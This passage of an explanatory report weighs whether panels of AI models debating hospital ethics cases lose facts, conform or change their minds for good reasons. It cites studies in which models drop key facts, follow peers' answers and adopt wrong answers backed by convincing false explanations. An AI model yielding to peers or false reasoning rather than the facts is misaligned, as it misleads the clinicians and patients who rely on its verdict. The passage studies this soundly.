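A discussion can also lose information. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) broke each case into short factual statements and marked the ones that could change someone's judgement. They gave each agent (a copy of a model taking part in the discussion) some of the facts and a starting position, let the group talk for three rounds, and checked which facts still appeared in any agent's latest message. Their moral cases were 710 posts on which human judges had not agreed, taken from the same kind of Reddit forum.

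Almost all the important facts appeared in the agents' first statements. After three rounds, groups of GPT-4.1 agents had dropped 54% to 65% of them, depending on who could hear whom. Groups of Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 agents had dropped 22% to 23%. The agents' positions converged at the same time. The facts that remained were more general than the ones the agents dropped. In the sister's case, "the patient has refused twice, the second time after speaking to a counsellor" might become "the patient values privacy".

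Some of the loss comes from ordinary summarizing. To measure how much discussion added, the researchers had GPT-4.1 agents write for three rounds without seeing one another's messages. On a separate set of cases drawn from the news, these agents dropped 19% of the important facts, compared with 68% in a full discussion.

Two remedies had limited effect. Telling the agents to be stubborn kept their positions apart but barely helped them retain the important facts. A mixed group of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60% of the important facts in the news cases, against 36% for a group of three GPT versions. But when each of the three models talked only to copies of itself, the groups kept 32%, 65% and 72%, an average of 56%. Most of the mixed group's advantage therefore seems to come from including Gemini and Qwen, and little from the mixing itself.

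Wan and colleagues also took clearer moral cases that a single model judged correctly when it had all the facts. After a group discussion, the final judgement was wrong in 19% of them. Because they chose only cases the model got right, discussion couldn't improve on its judgements, so the result doesn't prove that discussion makes judgements worse in general. It does show that a group can discuss a case and still get it wrong when a single model with all the facts would get it right.

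These losses are serious for anyone who reads only the closing statements. A hospital that keeps the opening statements can still find a fact that was raised in the first round and dropped in the third.

### Persuasion, conformity or second thoughts

A model may change its verdict during a discussion because of a good argument, because it is following the others, or for reasons unrelated to them. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate these causes. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 exam questions, and the researchers selected 1,040 on which the copies disagreed. Each copy then reconsidered each answer in three separate conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasons.

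Reconsidering alone changed 37% of the 5,200 answers. Of the answers that held firm, 29% switched to another copy's answer when the copy saw only what the others had chosen. A further 487 answers switched only when the copy could read the reasons as well. Because the questions have known answers, the researchers could sort the changes:

| What came before the change | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
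|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Seeing the others' answers | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Seeing their reasons as well | 166 | 146 | 175 |

In the bottom row, which covers the cases where reasons made the difference, the copies made slightly more new errors than corrections. They did a little better when they followed the others' bare answers, and best when they changed their answers after reconsidering alone. A majority vote was right 76.2% of the time at first, and 77.35% of the time both after the copies reconsidered alone and after a full exchange of reasons, but the full exchange required processing 57% more text.

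Plausible reasons can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. In another test, the researchers showed models one wrong answer from a supposed colleague. GPT-4o adopted it 64% of the time when it came without reasons and 87% of the time when it came with a convincing but false explanation. For the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 20% and 37%. These rates are higher than a hospital should expect, because the researchers had picked questions on which GPT-4o seemed easy to sway, but the explanation raised the rate for every model they tried.

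All of this concerns exam questions. Nobody could fill in the columns of the table for the sister's case, but the rows would still apply. If D switches from silence to a warning when asked to reconsider alone, the hospital knows that D didn't need the other models' arguments to change its verdict.

### Keeping the verdicts from before and after

Supporters of discussion are right that it can clear up misreadings. If E favors silence because it mistakenly thinks the disease is untreatable, A can quickly correct it, and the committee doesn't have to consider a case with no real dispute. The exam results show that models do correct one another. When at least one copy had the right answer, copies that were wrong switched to it more often than copies that were right switched away, after adjusting for how many other copies supported each copy's original answer.

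Free discussion can correct a misreading, but it shows the models one another's verdicts along with the facts. Giving every model the same checked facts, as in the earlier series of checks, would tell E about the treatment without revealing that three of the others favor a warning. But it wouldn't let a model answer an objection, and some considerations only come up when someone objects.

A hospital that wants discussion as well can keep four records:

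1. Each model's verdict, reasons and confidence before it sees any other model's answer.
2. Its verdict after reconsidering alone.
3. The whole discussion, including the order of speaking.
4. Its private verdict afterwards.

The first record has the strongest case. Turn-by-turn debate made the number of disputes depend on who spoke first, and in breast screening, second readers disagreed less often when they could see the first reader's decision. Reading one another's verdicts also moves models even further from the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires. Work by Hao and colleagues supports the second record, and the loss of facts during discussion supports the third. The fourth follows from the human experiments, in which people agreed to group verdicts they didn't hold. ADEPT, the simulated ethics committee, took its ballot after the personas had argued, so nobody can tell from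 its votes whether the debate changed any minds.

There is evidence for the separate parts, but nobody seems to have given an ethics committee both sets of verdicts and checked whether it made better decisions than with only one set.

Suppose the panel starts at 3–2 for warning the sister and ends at 5–0. If D and E both write that they had overlooked the treatment, a clerk can confirm from the notes that it exists, and the case may not need the committee. If E writes only that the others' view seems more balanced, the hospital should treat the case as still split and send it to the committee. The same rule protects a lone dissenter, who is under the most pressure to give way. A 4–1 vote that becomes 5–0 should still count as 4–1 unless the dissenter has corrected a mistake that a person can check.

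Using the disagreements from before debate gives a committee more to read. In the Moral Machine study, the models disagreed on 636 dilemmas before debate and 53 after it. No committee that meets twice a month could read the longer list. The shorter list would be very useful if the disagreements that remained after debate were the ones that deserved attention.

### A test of disagreement that survives

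Researchers could find out by adding one step to the experiment proposed earlier, in which a panel and a large, varied group of people judge the same random sample of a hospital's cases. After answering independently, the panel would reconsider every case in the three separate ways that Hao and colleagues used: alone, after seeing the other verdicts, and after a full discussion. The researchers would randomise the speaking order and repeat each discussion several times, because a disagreement may persist in one run but not in another.

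Suppose there are 1,000 cases and the results look like this:

| Signal | Cases to read | Contested among people | Share contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models split at first | 300 | 150 | 50% |
| Split survives discussion | 60 | 45 | 75% |

A committee with time for only 60 cases should read the survivors, because 60 cases picked at random from the first splits would contain about 30 contested ones. If it has time for 300, it should read all the first splits, because the survivors leave out 105 contested cases. The two percentages alone don't show this, so the researchers should compare signals for the same number of cases read.

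Random selection is also too weak a baseline. The hospital could choose 60 cases from the first splits by taking the 3–2 votes before the 4–1 votes, or by taking the splits that remain after each model reconsiders alone. If either method also found 45 contested cases, discussion would have added only extra computation. Disagreement that survives discussion would be the better signal for a busy committee if it still found clearly more contested cases than both methods.

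That comparison covers whether a case is contested, but a dissent can deserve attention even when nearly everyone agrees. To test this, the researchers could create dissents by giving one model information that the others lack. In some cases the information would be false, such as that the disease has no treatment. In others it would be true and important, such as that the patient fears violence at home if relatives learn of the result. Discussion should end the dissents based on false information. When the information is true, the other models should take it into account, or the dissenter should at least keep its verdict. If the models abandon both kinds of dissent about equally often, the hospital should decide which cases to escalate using the verdicts from before the discussion, and use the discussion only as reading material for the committee.
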